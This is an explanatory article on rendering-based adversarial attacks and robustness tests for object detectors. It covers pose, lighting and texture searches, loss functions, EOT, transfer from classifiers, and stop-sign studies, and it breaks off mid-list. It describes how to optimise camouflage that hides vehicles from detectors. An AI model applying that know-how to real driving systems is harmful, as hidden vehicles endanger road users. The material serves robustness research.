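# Rendering-based attacks on object detectors, and simulated weather, camera angle and orientation as a robustness test

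## What is a rendering-based attack on an object detector?

An object detector is a computer-vision model that finds the objects in an image, draws a box around each one and names it. Self-driving cars use detectors to find vehicles and pedestrians, and surveillance systems use them to find people. A classifier, by contrast, gives one label to the whole image. Both kinds of model sometimes fail on images that a person would easily understand, and researchers who study adversarial attacks deliberately search for such images. In a rendering-based attack, or rendering attack, they change the scene in front of the camera, or the image as a whole, until the model fails. Most of this work uses a renderer, a program that turns a description of a 3D scene into an image, because testing thousands of positions of a real object, such as a bus, would be impractical.

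Suppose a car approaches a junction and its camera captures a bus standing there. One way to make the car's detector miss the bus is to alter the image file rather than anything in the street. The attacker adds a small amount δ to the pixels, x′ = x + δ, and keeps δ under a fixed limit. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024) describes changes of this kind that disable a detector but that people cannot notice. The limit is usually small. In *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) let most attacks in their experiments change each colour value by at most 10 steps out of 255. The attacker also has to access the image between the camera and the model, which is difficult with a moving car.

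Another way is to paint the bus with an adversarial texture, a surface pattern optimised to mislead the detector. Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) used *ALLUDE*, a test system that runs on a game engine, to optimise such patterns for ten kinds of object under varying weather, camera movement and detectors. By their measure, the pattern hid the bus in eight of the ten set-ups they could score. They allowed changes of up to 128 steps out of 255, so anyone at the junction would easily see the paint.

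An attack can also work without altering the bus itself. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) found that image classifiers recognised a school bus extremely well from the front but failed on the same bus when it was flipped over or too close to the camera. They call such a position and orientation an adversarial pose. Fog, dusk or a higher camera might cause similar failures. A rendering attack changes the scene, so painting or moving the bus counts, but altering individual pixels in the image does not.

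### Two meanings of "rendering"

The literature uses the word in two senses, and they support different experiments.

In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues use "rendering" to mean changing a finished image. A function r turns an image x into a changed image x′ = r(x), and the attack succeeds if the model's answer for x′ is wrong. The survey cites work on rotating and shifting images, recolouring them, and camouflaging them in natural-looking styles, all from image classification. Trying rotation, shifting or recolouring takes only a photograph and a few lines of code.

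In the other sense, the renderer creates the image. *Differentiable Rendering* (Kato, Beker and colleagues, 2020) describes the renderer as a function that takes shape, material, camera and lighting as inputs and outputs an image. Alcorn and colleagues use nearly the same inputs, φ = {V, T, B, C, L}, which stand for the vertices of the object's mesh, its texture images, the background, the camera and the lights, and they write the image as R(φ). To move the bus, they add six more numbers, three for its position and three for its rotation. All of these are scene parameters, the numbers a renderer takes as input. A rendering attack in this sense searches over some of them while keeping the rest fixed. A differentiable renderer also computes how each pixel would change if a parameter changed slightly, which can speed up the search.

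The difference between transforming a photograph and rendering a 3D scene matters more for a detector than for a classifier. Rotating a photograph of a bus by 30 degrees also rotates the road and the sky, and it can't reveal the roof if the photograph doesn't show it, whereas rendering a 3D scene from a higher viewpoint can. A classifier's correct answer is still "bus" after the rotation, but a detector's also includes the position of the bus, so we have to move the true boxes with the image before we can tell whether the detector failed. A renderer can compute the new box from the positions of the bus and the camera in the scene.

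### What a detector returns, and how to score it

For each object, a detector returns a box (two coordinates for its position, plus a height and a width), a class label and a confidence score. Internally, it proposes many more boxes than there are objects, and several usually cover the same object. Detectors commonly remove these duplicates with non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the box with the highest score, discards boxes of the same class that overlap it by more than a set amount, and repeats this with the remaining boxes. According to *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), most detectors built on convolutional networks still use NMS, but the YOLO26 detector instead learns to give one box per object. Detectors in the DETR family, which use the transformer architecture, also do without NMS and predict the whole set of objects at once.

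Non-maximum suppression (NMS) makes it harder for an attacker to hide an object. If the highest-scoring box on the object loses its score, NMS keeps the next-best box, so the attack has to lower the scores of all the candidates. *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* adds that detectors are harder to attack than classifiers because they learn location, confidence and class together, under several training objectives.

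Evaluators judge a detector's box by its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box, which is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Say the true box around the bus is 200 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 50 pixels too far to the right. The shared area is 150 × 100 = 15,000 pixels, the combined area is 25,000, and the IoU is 0.6. If the box is 80 pixels off, the IoU drops to 12,000 / 28,000, or about 0.43. The usual threshold is 0.5, so the detector gets credit for only the first box.

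The standard summary score is mean average precision at that threshold, written mAP@50. Bolya, Foley and colleagues (2020), in *TIDE*, set out the calculation. The evaluator matches each true object to at most one box of the right class with sufficient overlap, then sorts all boxes from all images by confidence and goes down the list. At each step precision is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects found so far. Here is an invented case with four buses in a handful of images:

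| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The detector never finds the fourth bus. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, after a smoothing step that stops precision from rising as recall grows. For buses, it is 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. If the average precision for pedestrians in the same images is 0.91, mAP@50 over the two classes is 0.80.

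If an attack hides the bus that the detector found with confidence 0.95, average precision for buses falls from 0.69 to 0.42. If the attack instead leaves every bus visible and only raises the confidence of the false box from 0.70 to 0.99, average precision still falls, to 0.56. So a drop in mAP@50 does not show what went wrong, although a missed bus and a phantom bus are very different problems for a car about to enter the junction.

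Papers also use the names inconsistently. Many report an average over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and call it mAP, and Nguyen and colleagues define average precision differently from Bolya and colleagues. Readers therefore need to check the definitions before comparing figures from two papers. Computing mAP also requires a confidence value for every box, so models that don't provide one can't be scored this way. *Evaluating Large Vision-language Models for Surgical Tool Detection* (2026) counts errors by type for that reason.

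### Ways to fail

Bolya and colleagues sort a detector's errors into six types, using an IoU of 0.5 as the mark of a good box and 0.1 as the mark of a box that touches nothing relevant. In terms of the junction:

- The detector reports no bus at all (a missed object).
- It draws a good box and writes "truck" on it (a wrong label).
- It writes "bus" on a box whose IoU with the real one lies between 0.1 and 0.5 (a misplaced box).
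- It gets both label and position wrong in this way.
- It reports the same bus twice.
- It reports a bus where there is only road (an invented object).

Attackers try to cause roughly the same errors. Nguyen and colleagues list vanishing, miscategorisation and fabrication, and add an attack on speed, which creates so many false boxes that non-maximum suppression (NMS) is overloaded. How much each error matters depends on the application. Bolya and colleagues note that a slightly misplaced box may be harmless in tumour detection, where a doctor can correct it, but ruinous for a robot that has to grasp the object. Mistaking a bus for a truck may matter little in a self-driving car, which will probably still brake.

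Most adversarial textures are designed to make a detector miss an object. Missed objects are hard to study because the detector predicts no box for them that could be examined. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) estimates how likely each predicted box is to be wrong, so it has to count missed objects separately.

### Attack or test

The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes an attack on a model's integrity as "deliberate interference" that makes the model produce what the adversary wants. The same search code can be used to find a paint pattern that hides a bus from a detector or the fog density at which the detector misses the bus. The difference between an attack and a test is whether the condition can arise by itself. An optimised pattern appears on a bus only if somebody puts it there, but fog, rain and low sun occur naturally, and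 crashes can leave buses on their sides. Nguyen and colleagues argue that rendering methods are useful in practice because they can simulate bad weather, camera angles and object orientations for systems such as autonomous vehicles and surveillance cameras.

Worst-case search looks for the most harmful condition within an allowed range, rather than measuring average performance. A weather test with no attacker shows what it can find. *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) tested three detectors under 4,201 combinations of fog and low light. It counted the combinations at which each detector met a common requirement for F1, a score that combines precision and recall. YOLO11s met the requirement at 3,007 combinations, Faster R-CNN at 2,266 and RT-DETR-L at 489. YOLO11s also had the best score on clear images. But with fog at 0.5 and low light at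 1.0 on the study's scales, it scored 0.643, slightly below the others' 0.663 and 0.667, and was the only detector to miss the requirement. Someone choosing a detector by its clear-weather score, or by the number of conditions it passes, would not have learned about that failure.

The distinction between attack and condition also affects how to count an attack's successes. In 14 of the 100 set-ups that Phute and colleagues sampled, weather and camera movement alone made the detector miss the unpainted object. Counting every missed object as a success for the paint would have wrongly included those 14. Studies should therefore report the benign detection rate, which is how often the detector finds the unpainted object under the same conditions. Phute and colleagues excluded the 14 set-ups and scored the other 86.

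### Access and transfer

An attacker's chances of success depend on what they know about the model. NIST calls an attack white-box when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, and black-box when the attacker has little or no knowledge and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. In a gray-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the learned weights. A criminal is unlikely to have white-box access, but a manufacturer testing its own detector usually does. NIST gives testing against worst-case adversaries as the main reason to study white-box attacks.

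*Agent-OBJ* (2026) is a recent black-box example, meaning that its search uses only the detectors' outputs. A language model repeatedly edits the text prompts that generate a pedestrian-like 3D object, and a renderer inserts the object into a driving scene. Two detectors then process the scene, one using a camera image and the other using both camera and lidar data. The aim is to find an object that both detectors miss from every viewpoint in a set, so testing each candidate takes two queries per viewpoint.

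An attacker without access to the target detector can also prepare the attack on another model and hope it works on the target. This is called transfer, and three kinds of it matter for rendering attacks.

The most familiar kind of transfer is across models, where a pattern made against one detector also fools another. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish easier cases, such as the same detector trained on different data or given images at a different resolution, from the harder case of a different detection algorithm. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) identifies transfer across models as one of two main bottlenecks for attacks that use painted vehicles. The other is remaining effective in the physical world.

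Transfer across tasks means that a failure found on a classifier also occurs in a detector. Alcorn and colleagues tested this with their adversarial poses. Much of the early work used classifiers, so its relevance to detectors depends largely on whether the failures transfer.

Transfer across renderers means that the detector still fails when a different program draws the scene. If the failure disappears, the search may have exploited a quirk of the first program's shading rather than a weakness of the model. This kind of transfer is easy to confuse with transfer across models, because many experiments change both the renderer and the model at once. Phute and colleagues took vehicle patterns from earlier papers, redrew them in a newer game engine and showed them to DETR. Where a pattern stopped working, the cause could have been the new detector or the new engine, and the result alone does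 not show which.

### Where the gap is

Nguyen and colleagues list rendering attacks among the open areas for research and call them "underexplored" for object detection. Taken at face value, this would mean that hardly anyone has tried rendering attacks on detectors. A count from the same year points elsewhere. Hull, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *RenderBender*, surveyed attacks that use differentiable rendering and classed 24 of their 28 works as attack papers. Eighteen of the 24 sought misclassification and 17 sought misdetection, with many papers seeking both. By what they manipulated, the papers look much less balanced:

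| Part of the scene | Attack papers |
|---|---|
| Texture | 15 |
| Geometry (the object's shape) | 7 |
| Pose | 5 |
| Illumination | 2 |
| Sensors (the camera or lidar) | 1 |

The counts are rough. The 24 papers include two general ones on machine-learning security from 2016, although Hull and colleagues date the first adversarial uses of differentiable rendering to 2019. But no plausible correction would make the gap between 17 and 18 nearly as large as the gap between 15 and 1.

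The two surveys disagree mostly because they cover different kinds of attack. Nguyen and colleagues concentrated on attacks that alter pixels, and their list of methods includes none of the vehicle-camouflage papers that make up much of the texture row in *RenderBender*. "Underexplored" is therefore wrong for texture, but it holds up well for pose, light and camera. If anything, the table overstates how much of that work is on detectors. The pose studies that Hull and colleagues describe aimed to fool image classifiers and a model that answers questions about pictures, and the one sensor study attacked face recognition. Among the pose studies, only the paper by Alcorn and colleagues involves a detector, and only to test whether the attack transfers to it.

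Hull and colleagues attribute the shortage of work on lighting to a lack of tools. Tools have since improved. *UNDREAM* (Phute et al., 2025) joined a differentiable renderer to a photorealistic simulator, with control over weather, lighting and camera angle. *ALLUDE* offers nine weather and lighting conditions and five camera paths, but the experimenter picks the weather and camera path in advance, and all four of its search methods change only the paint.

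## How does a search through scene settings find a failure?

A search needs a scene, limits on what may change, and a number that measures how badly the model is doing. That number is the loss, L, and it rises as the model's answer gets worse. If f is the model, y the correct answer and Φ the set of allowed scenes, the problem is

φ* = argmax L(f(R(φ)), y), over all φ in Φ

The search tries to find the allowed scene on which the model does worst. Studies differ mainly in which scene parameters they let vary, how they define the loss and how they search for its maximum.

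Alcorn and colleagues fixed everything except the six pose numbers, w. They often searched for the pose that maximised f_t, the probability that the classifier gave to one chosen wrong label t: w* = argmax f_t(R(w; φ)). They also kept the centre of the object inside the camera's view and within a fixed range of depths. These limits are needed because the search could otherwise produce a wrong label by pushing the bus out of the picture, just as an unlimited weather search could produce one with fog too thick for anyone to see the bus.

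### The loss for a detector

With a classifier, the search only has to lower the probability of the correct label. With a detector, it has to lower the scores of all the candidate boxes on the object. *RAUCA* (2024), a method for camouflaging vehicles, does this by giving each box a score:

score = IoU with the true box × confidence in the class × objectness

Objectness is the detector's estimate that the box contains an object of any kind. Here is an invented example for the bus at the junction:

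| Box | IoU | Class confidence | Objectness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight box on the bus | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Loose box on the bus | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Box on another bus across the road | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |

The search ignores the other bus because its box doesn't overlap the target. It has to lower both of the remaining scores, since removing the tight box alone would leave the loose one. *FCA* (2021), another camouflage method, uses the same three components but gives each its own term in the loss. *Agent-OBJ* takes the highest confidence in the target class among all detections that overlap the object. If that maximum is low, the confidence of every other overlapping detection is too, and an attacker can compute the maximum from the detector's outputs alone.

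With any of these losses, the search may lower only the confidence in "bus", and the detector may still draw a good box around the bus but label it "truck". To prevent this, *ACTIVE* (2023) lowers the confidence for every valid class. The tester has to decide before the search starts whether a bus labelled "truck" counts as a failure, because the right loss depends on it.

### Searching without gradients

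The simplest method is random search, which draws scenes at random, renders each one, records the loss, and keeps the worst scene found. Alcorn and colleagues tried this on 30 3D objects, 20 of them vehicles and the rest mostly street items such as traffic lights. Their main target was Inception-v3, an image classifier that chooses among 1,000 labels. They drew positions and rotation angles uniformly and rendered each object against a plain background. For the median object, the classifier was right in only 3.09% of the poses, so finding a failure took almost no searching.

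Finding a pose that produces one chosen wrong label is harder. Distance to the camera mattered a lot, so the researchers first tried 10 random poses at each of 30 distances and then concentrated on the most promising distances.

Finite differences make better use of each render. The search changes one parameter slightly in both directions and measures the slope of the loss:

slope ≈ [L(w + h/2) − L(w − h/2)] / h

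It does this for every parameter and then moves all of them a little in the direction that makes the model worse.

In this example with invented numbers, the search tries to lower the detector's score for the bus by changing only the bus's rotation. At 40° the score is 0.72. The search renders the bus at 39° and 41° and gets scores of 0.74 and 0.70, so the slope is (0.70 − 0.74) / 2 = −0.02 per degree, and turning the bus further lowers the score. With a step size of 250, the search turns the bus by 250 × 0.02 = 5°, to 45°. It then renders the bus at 44° and 46° and gets 0.61 and 0.53. The slope is now −0.04 per degree, so the next step is 10°. At 55° the score is 0.21, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 no longer reports the bus.

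Each step of the search takes two renders per parameter. Alcorn and colleagues stored each angle as a sine and a cosine, so that 0° and 360° counted as the same rotation. This raised the number of parameters from six to nine, so each step took 18 renders. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017) describe a variant in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space* that needs fewer renders because it tests only a random subset of the parameters at each step.

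A search that uses finite differences can also get stuck. If the score dips to 0.6 at 70° and rises on both sides, the search stops there, even if the detector would miss the bus at 160°.

### Gradients through the renderer

A differentiable renderer removes the need to nudge parameters one at a time. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, set out the method for a scene's lighting, U, and the rendered image, I. They use a cost C that falls as the classifier gets worse, and apply the chain rule:

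∂C/∂U = ∂C/∂I × ∂I/∂U

The first factor is how the loss changes with each pixel. Backpropagation through the classifier gives this, as in a pixel attack, so the method needs white-box access. The second factor is how each pixel changes with each lighting parameter, which the renderer computes. Multiplying the two gives the slope of the loss for every lighting parameter at once. Liu and colleagues described the light with 147 numbers and usually fooled the classifier in fewer than ten steps, which took a few seconds. Changing an object's shape adds another factor, because moving a corner of the surface tilts it, and the tilt changes the shading.

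The second factor is hard to get from an ordinary graphics program. Most real-time programs build objects from triangles and draw them by rasterisation. For each pixel, the program finds the triangles that cover it, picks the one nearest to the camera and computes a colour from that triangle.

Kato and colleagues illustrate the problem with a white triangle beside two black ones. If a corner of the white triangle moves slightly, a pixel inside it stays white, so the slope is zero. If the corner moves far enough, the edge crosses the pixel, which abruptly turns black. The zero slope therefore gives no information about this change. The same problem occurs at the outline of a bus against the road whenever the bus moves.

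Differentiable renderers get round this in several ways. OpenDR leaves the image as it is and approximates the slope from neighbouring pixels, so an edge close to a pixel does affect the result. Soft Rasterizer instead changes the image so that every triangle contributes to a pixel's colour, with a weight that depends on its distance from the pixel and from the camera. Edges then fade gradually and the slope is no longer zero, but the image is blurred. DIB-R reduces the blur by treating only the background pixels this way. Some renderers that simulate the physics of light sample extra points along the edges of objects. Kato and colleagues describe this as slow, with large random variation in the estimated slopes.

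Colour and light are much easier to search than pose, because the colour calculation is smooth once the program has picked a triangle. This may help explain why so many more papers have attacked texture than pose. Liu and colleagues ignored changes in which surfaces are visible, an approximation that holds only for tiny movements, and left adversarial poses for future work.

Realism is a separate difficulty. Game engines such as Unreal Engine can draw convincing streets and weather but provide no gradients. In *UNDREAM*, Phute et al. split the work between two programs:

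1. Unreal Engine draws the scene, and the detector processes the image.
2. The software computes how the loss changes with each pixel.
3. Mitsuba, a differentiable renderer holding a copy of the object and camera in the same positions, turns those pixel slopes into changes to the paint.
4. The new paint goes back onto the object in Unreal Engine, and the cycle repeats.

In their demonstration, this reduced a DETR detector's mAP from 100% to 6.9%, with no limit on how visible the paint could be. Mitsuba doesn't support complex weather, so the slopes presumably leave out some of the ways fog or rain changes the paint's appearance.

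A newer option is 3D Gaussian splatting, which builds a scene from many soft, semi-transparent blobs fitted to photographs. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses it because it is fast, realistic and differentiable.

### Which search works best?

Alcorn and colleagues compared three searches on their 30 objects. For each object, they took the 50 wrong labels that random search had produced most often and tried 50 times to produce each one. Each attempt started from a promising random pose and ran for 100 steps.

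| Search | Median share of attempts that hit the target label | Median highest probability of that label |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 78% | 0.29 |
| Finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Gradients from a differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 |

They warn that the 32% is not directly comparable with the other two figures, because the differentiable renderer needed separately prepared 3D models and different lighting, which they matched by eye. They still believed that finite differences gave more stable slopes, because they found the renderer's slopes noisy. But they used an early renderer that approximates gradients, so the result is poor evidence about current differentiable renderers.

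Some of the gap between random search's 78% and finite differences' 92% may come from extra renders. Finite differences take 18 renders per step, or 1,800 over 100 steps, whereas random search as described draws one new pose per step. On the other hand, the target labels were ones that random search had already found often, which should have helped it. Its 78% is impressive for a method that needs no gradients and only a few lines of code.

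### Searching with a distribution

Pure random search doesn't use the results from earlier scenes. A common improvement for black-box models is the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy (CMA-ES). It draws a batch of scenes from a bell-shaped distribution over the scene parameters, then renders and scores them. It moves the centre of the distribution towards the scenes with the highest loss, stretches the distribution in the directions that raised the loss, and draws again. Because it needs only the model's outputs, sudden jumps at the edges of objects disrupt the search much less.

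Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, used this method on classifiers they had trained on half a million rendered images. They started from correctly classified images and searched nearby camera and light settings within the range used in training. For the ResNet18 classifier, changing the camera produced an error in 71% of cases, with an average change of only 1.83% of the camera's range. Changing the light produced an error in 42% of cases, with an average change of 6.52%. However, the ResNet was only about 75% accurate on new images from the same range, so there were many errors nearby to find.

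CMA-ES can get stuck too. *MAPS* (2026) used it for the opposite purpose: for each of 2,618 3D objects, it searched for a setting of nine scene parameters at which a classifier recognised the object. Because a single run could settle on a poor solution, the search restarted up to ten times per object. With three classifiers to try, only five objects remained unrecognised. If such a search is used as a safety test, one run that finds no failure is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

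Some searches look for a distribution of harmful scene settings rather than a single one. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) did this for lighting conditions, to cover more varied possibilities. It targeted vision-language models, which answer questions about images. According to *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), ViewFool does something similar for camera positions.

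*SADA* (Hamdi, Müller and Ghanem, 2018) applies the idea to a detector, YOLOv3, and treats both the detector and the renderer as black boxes. It renders objects from 12 classes, including buses, cars and trucks, in an urban scene with eight free parameters. The method samples settings at random and keeps those on which the detector scores worst. It then trains a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks that learns to imitate examples, to produce more settings like them. The paper measures success by the share of newly generated settings on which the detector fails.

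A range of failing settings is more useful to a tester than a single bad image, because one failing angle could be a fluke that no car will ever encounter. If the detector fails across a range of low camera angles and dim light, engineers can photograph real buses in those conditions and check whether it fails on the photographs too.

### Six numbers or a million

The number of free parameters largely determines which search method is practical. A texture of 512 × 512 points with three colour values each has 786,432 numbers, so a single finite-difference step would take about 1.6 million renders. A differentiable renderer gives the slope for every number in one backward pass. Plain trial and error is practical when there are only six pose numbers, or two for fog and darkness.

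More parameters also give an attacker finer control. Changing one spot of paint affects a few pixels, but turning the bus or dimming the sun affects thousands at once. Zeng and colleagues measured the difference on 233 rendered images that two classifiers had labelled correctly, limiting the changes to the image so that people would hardly notice them. Against AlexNet, altering pixels succeeded every time, altering the direction the surface faces at each point succeeded in 89% of cases, changing the light in 30%, and changing the material in 19%.

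They then used a differentiable renderer to search for surface directions, light and material that would reproduce the images altered by successful pixel attacks. AlexNet kept the wrong label in only 8 cases and returned to the correct one in the vast majority. They acknowledge that a better renderer or search might do somewhat better. Still, most pixel attacks seem to correspond to nothing that could happen in front of a camera. A detector's resistance to pixel noise is therefore a poor guide to how well it will recognize an overturned bus.

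When Zeng and colleagues used a more realistic, non-differentiable renderer and searched over position, rotation, colour and light, they fooled AlexNet in only 14 of 102 cases. Alcorn and colleagues, by contrast, found the classifier wrong in almost every random pose. The main reason for the difference is probably that Zeng and colleagues allowed only subtle changes, whereas an overturned bus is an obvious change. A robustness test can include obvious changes as long as people can still recognise the bus.

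### One pattern for many views

The searches so far look for a bad scene. Someone painting a bus has a different problem, because the same pattern has to work as the bus turns, the light changes and the camera approaches. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced the standard solution, Expectation over Transformation (EOT). It optimises the pattern for its average effect over many randomly drawn views:

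maximise over x′: E[log P(wrong label | t(x′))] − λ E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

x is the original texture, x′ the altered one, and t(x′) the image of the object from a random view t. E is the average over views. The first term rewards a confident wrong answer, and the second penalises visible differences, d, with weight λ.

At each step, the method renders a batch of 40 views with varying distance, rotation, light and background, averages the slopes, and adjusts the texture. Each batch has at least eight new views and reuses the rest to save time. Within each view, the object stays put and only its texture changes, so the problem with edges doesn't arise. Every pixel is a fixed weighted sum of texture values plus a constant, t(x) = Mx + b, and the weights M are the slopes.

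Athalye and colleagues tested 200 combinations of a 3D object and a randomly chosen wrong label. On average, Inception-v3 gave the chosen label in 83.4% of new views. They also 3D-printed two of the objects, a turtle and a baseball, and photographed each 100 times. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and the baseball an espresso in 59.

Lou and colleagues say that attacks on vehicle detectors typically use the same formula, with the detector's loss in place of the label, and they object to the averaging. If a pattern cuts the detector's score for the bus to 0.1 from nine directions but leaves it at 0.9 from the tenth, the average is 0.18. That looks like a success, but a car approaching from the tenth direction still detects the bus easily. Their method searches for the views and lighting in which the pattern works worst and concentrates the optimisation there.

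## Do failures found on classifiers carry over to detectors?

Most of the searches described so far attacked image classifiers, and detectors might not fail on the same scenes. Detectors work differently and often learn from different photographs with different labels. But both kinds of model learn from photographs that people chose to take, and few of these show objects in unusual positions, such as an overturned bus, so they may share some failures.

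Poses that fool a classifier usually fool a detector too, but largely because both models fail on most unusual poses. Patterns painted to fool a classifier have carried over much less well.

### The pose test on YOLOv3

Alcorn and colleagues ran the most direct test. They took images of objects in poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified and showed them to YOLOv3, then a leading detector. Inception-v3 was trained on ImageNet's labels and YOLOv3 on the 80 labels in COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs with boxes around the objects, so the test could use only objects with a label in both datasets. YOLOv3 also had to be right on more than 70% of 36 ordinary views of each object, which showed it upright, from different sides and at three distances. Thirteen of the 30 objects qualified.

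They counted an image as correct if YOLOv3 found a single object in it and gave it the right label.

| Images | Poses per object | YOLOv3 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary upright views | 36 | 93.80% |
| Random poses that Inception-v3 got right | 30 | 81.03% |
| Random poses that Inception-v3 got wrong | 1,350 | 24.50% |

In both random sets, Inception-v3 was at least 90% confident in its answer. YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 misclassified and on about 19% of those it classified correctly. If the two models' failures were unrelated, these rates would be roughly equal.

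The spread around the average is very wide. The table below shows it, along with how often Inception-v3 correctly classified random poses of each object.

| Object (label YOLOv3 had to give) | Inception-v3 correct on random poses | YOLOv3 correct where Inception-v3 was right | YOLOv3 correct where Inception-v3 was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus (bus) | 3.5% | 60% | 0.3% |
| Moving van (truck) | 0.5% | 80% | 1.1% |
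| Trailer truck (truck) | 1.3% | 73% | 1.9% |
| Police van (car) | 1.0% | 83% | 4.1% |
| Tiger cat (cat) | 7.4% | 83% | 13.4% |
| Park bench (bench) | 5.7% | 73% | 15.6% |
| Beach wagon (car) | 0.6% | 100% | 17.2% |
| Street sign (stop sign) | 26.3% | 87% | 25.0% |
| Motor scooter (motorcycle) | 20.5% | 60% | 28.4% |
| German shepherd (dog) | 9.6% | 93% | 30.1% |
| Bald eagle (bird) | 13.3% | 80% | 44.2% |
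| Umbrella (umbrella) | 49.9% | 83% | 67.2% |
| Jeans (person) | 2.7% | 97% | 69.85% |

YOLOv3 recognised the school bus in only 4 of the 1,350 poses that had fooled the classifier. Across the six vehicles, it was right on about 9% of the poses that had fooled the classifier, compared with 76% of those the classifier had got right. For testing a driving system, these figures matter more than the overall average. The high score for jeans is inflated because the detector got credit for reporting a person.

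### What else could explain the gap?

Distance is the most obvious alternative explanation for the four-to-one ratio. The poses that Inception-v3 got right were mostly close to the camera, so the comparison set consists largely of big, clear objects. The failures came from a much wider range of distances, since random search placed objects anywhere within a depth of 28 units, whereas the ordinary views used distances of 4, 6 and 8. Many of the failures must therefore show objects that are small as well as oddly turned, and small objects are harder to detect. Some of the ratio probably reflects size rather than orientation. The classifier also failed often when the researchers changed only an object's rotation, but they published no such breakdown for YOLOv3.

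Alcorn and colleagues didn't measure the overlap (IoU) between YOLOv3's box and the true one, so a correctly labelled box around half a bus would have counted as a success. If they had required a minimum IoU, the detector might have done worse in all three sets. The results also don't separate missed objects from wrong labels.

The comparison set for the school bus is also small. YOLOv3 recognised the bus in 18 of the 30 poses that the classifier had got right, which is compatible with a true rate from about 41% to 77%. The average over all 390 comparison poses is much more precise.

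The researchers used a plain background because a classifier can sometimes classify an object by its surroundings. YOLOv3 didn't need a road to recognise upright vehicles, since it scored 93.80% on the ordinary views. A road might help it recognise an overturned bus, or might make the bus harder to separate from the background. We can't tell which from this experiment, and it covers only one detector.

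### Would random poses have done as well?

Inception-v3 failed on about 97% of random poses of the median object, so knowing that it failed on a particular pose gives very little information about that pose. The word "transfer" can therefore mislead, because it suggests that finding a failure on one model helped to find one on the other.

AlexNet misclassified poses that had fooled Inception-v3 at almost the same rate as random poses, so its high error rate on them is weak evidence of transfer. For the median object, it misclassified 99.9% of the poses that had fooled Inception-v3. In a separate experiment, it misclassified a median of 99.67% of random poses.

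Alcorn and colleagues give no failure rate for YOLOv3 on random poses, but their figures allow a rough estimate. For the school bus, Inception-v3 was right on 3.48% of random poses, and YOLOv3 was right on 60% of those and on 0.30% of the rest:

0.0348 × 60% + 0.9652 × 0.30% ≈ 2.4%

The same calculation for all 13 objects gives an average failure rate of about 71%. On poses selected because the classifier failed on them, the rate was only slightly higher, at 75.5%. The 71% estimate assumes that the poses on which the classifier was very confident resemble the others, which may not be true, but the gap between the two rates would have to be much larger to change the conclusion. A tester looking for bad poses gains little from using a classifier's failures instead of running the detector on random poses.

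The classifier's successes are more informative about the detector than its failures are. When Inception-v3 was confident and correct, YOLOv3's failure rate fell from about 71% to 19%, although distance again explains some of the drop.

The evidence of shared mistakes is better between classifiers. ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 27.7% of its misclassifications, and AlexNet did so in 10.1%. This is far more agreement than chance would produce with 1,000 possible labels. The researchers couldn't run the same check on YOLOv3, because its 80 labels overlapped too little with the classifier's.

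By the same rough estimate, the detector did better than the classifier on random poses of these 13 objects, getting 29% correct compared with 11%. Its task was easier in one respect, because "car" covers both a beach wagon and a police van, while the classifier had to tell them apart.

### Stop signs that fooled only classifiers

Early experiments with altered stop signs suggested that failures don't carry over from classifiers to detectors. In 2017, Evtimov and colleagues covered stop signs with posters and stickers that made classifiers misread them. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two ordinary detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photographs and videos from that study. Both detectors found every altered sign in the photographs, and in the videos they detected altered signs about as well as real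 ones.

Lu and colleagues blamed how the original experiment prepared its images. Evtimov's team cropped each image to the sign and shrank it to 32 × 32 pixels before classifying it. A tight crop makes a distant sign look much like a near one and removes most of the effect of a slanted view. A detector chooses its own box, which is rarely centred exactly on the sign, so the pattern has to work at many slightly different positions within the box. Each YOLO prediction also draws on at least 64 × 64 pixels, so a pattern may have to change more pixels to have the same effect.

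They claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical pattern that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune. They said such a pattern would have to survive changes in scale, angle, lighting and box position. Two months later, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017) again noted that Faster R-CNN reliably detected the Evtimov signs.

The most complete reply came in April 2018. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, optimised the pattern against Faster R-CNN itself, with white-box access. This detector works in two stages: it first proposes regions that might contain an object and then labels each region. The attack repeats the following steps:

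1. It pastes the sign onto a random background at a random size, position and angle, as in Expectation over Transformation (EOT).
2. It runs the first stage of the detector and keeps the regions that remain after the removal of duplicates.
3. It holds those regions fixed and adjusts the pattern to push the average result towards the wrong label.

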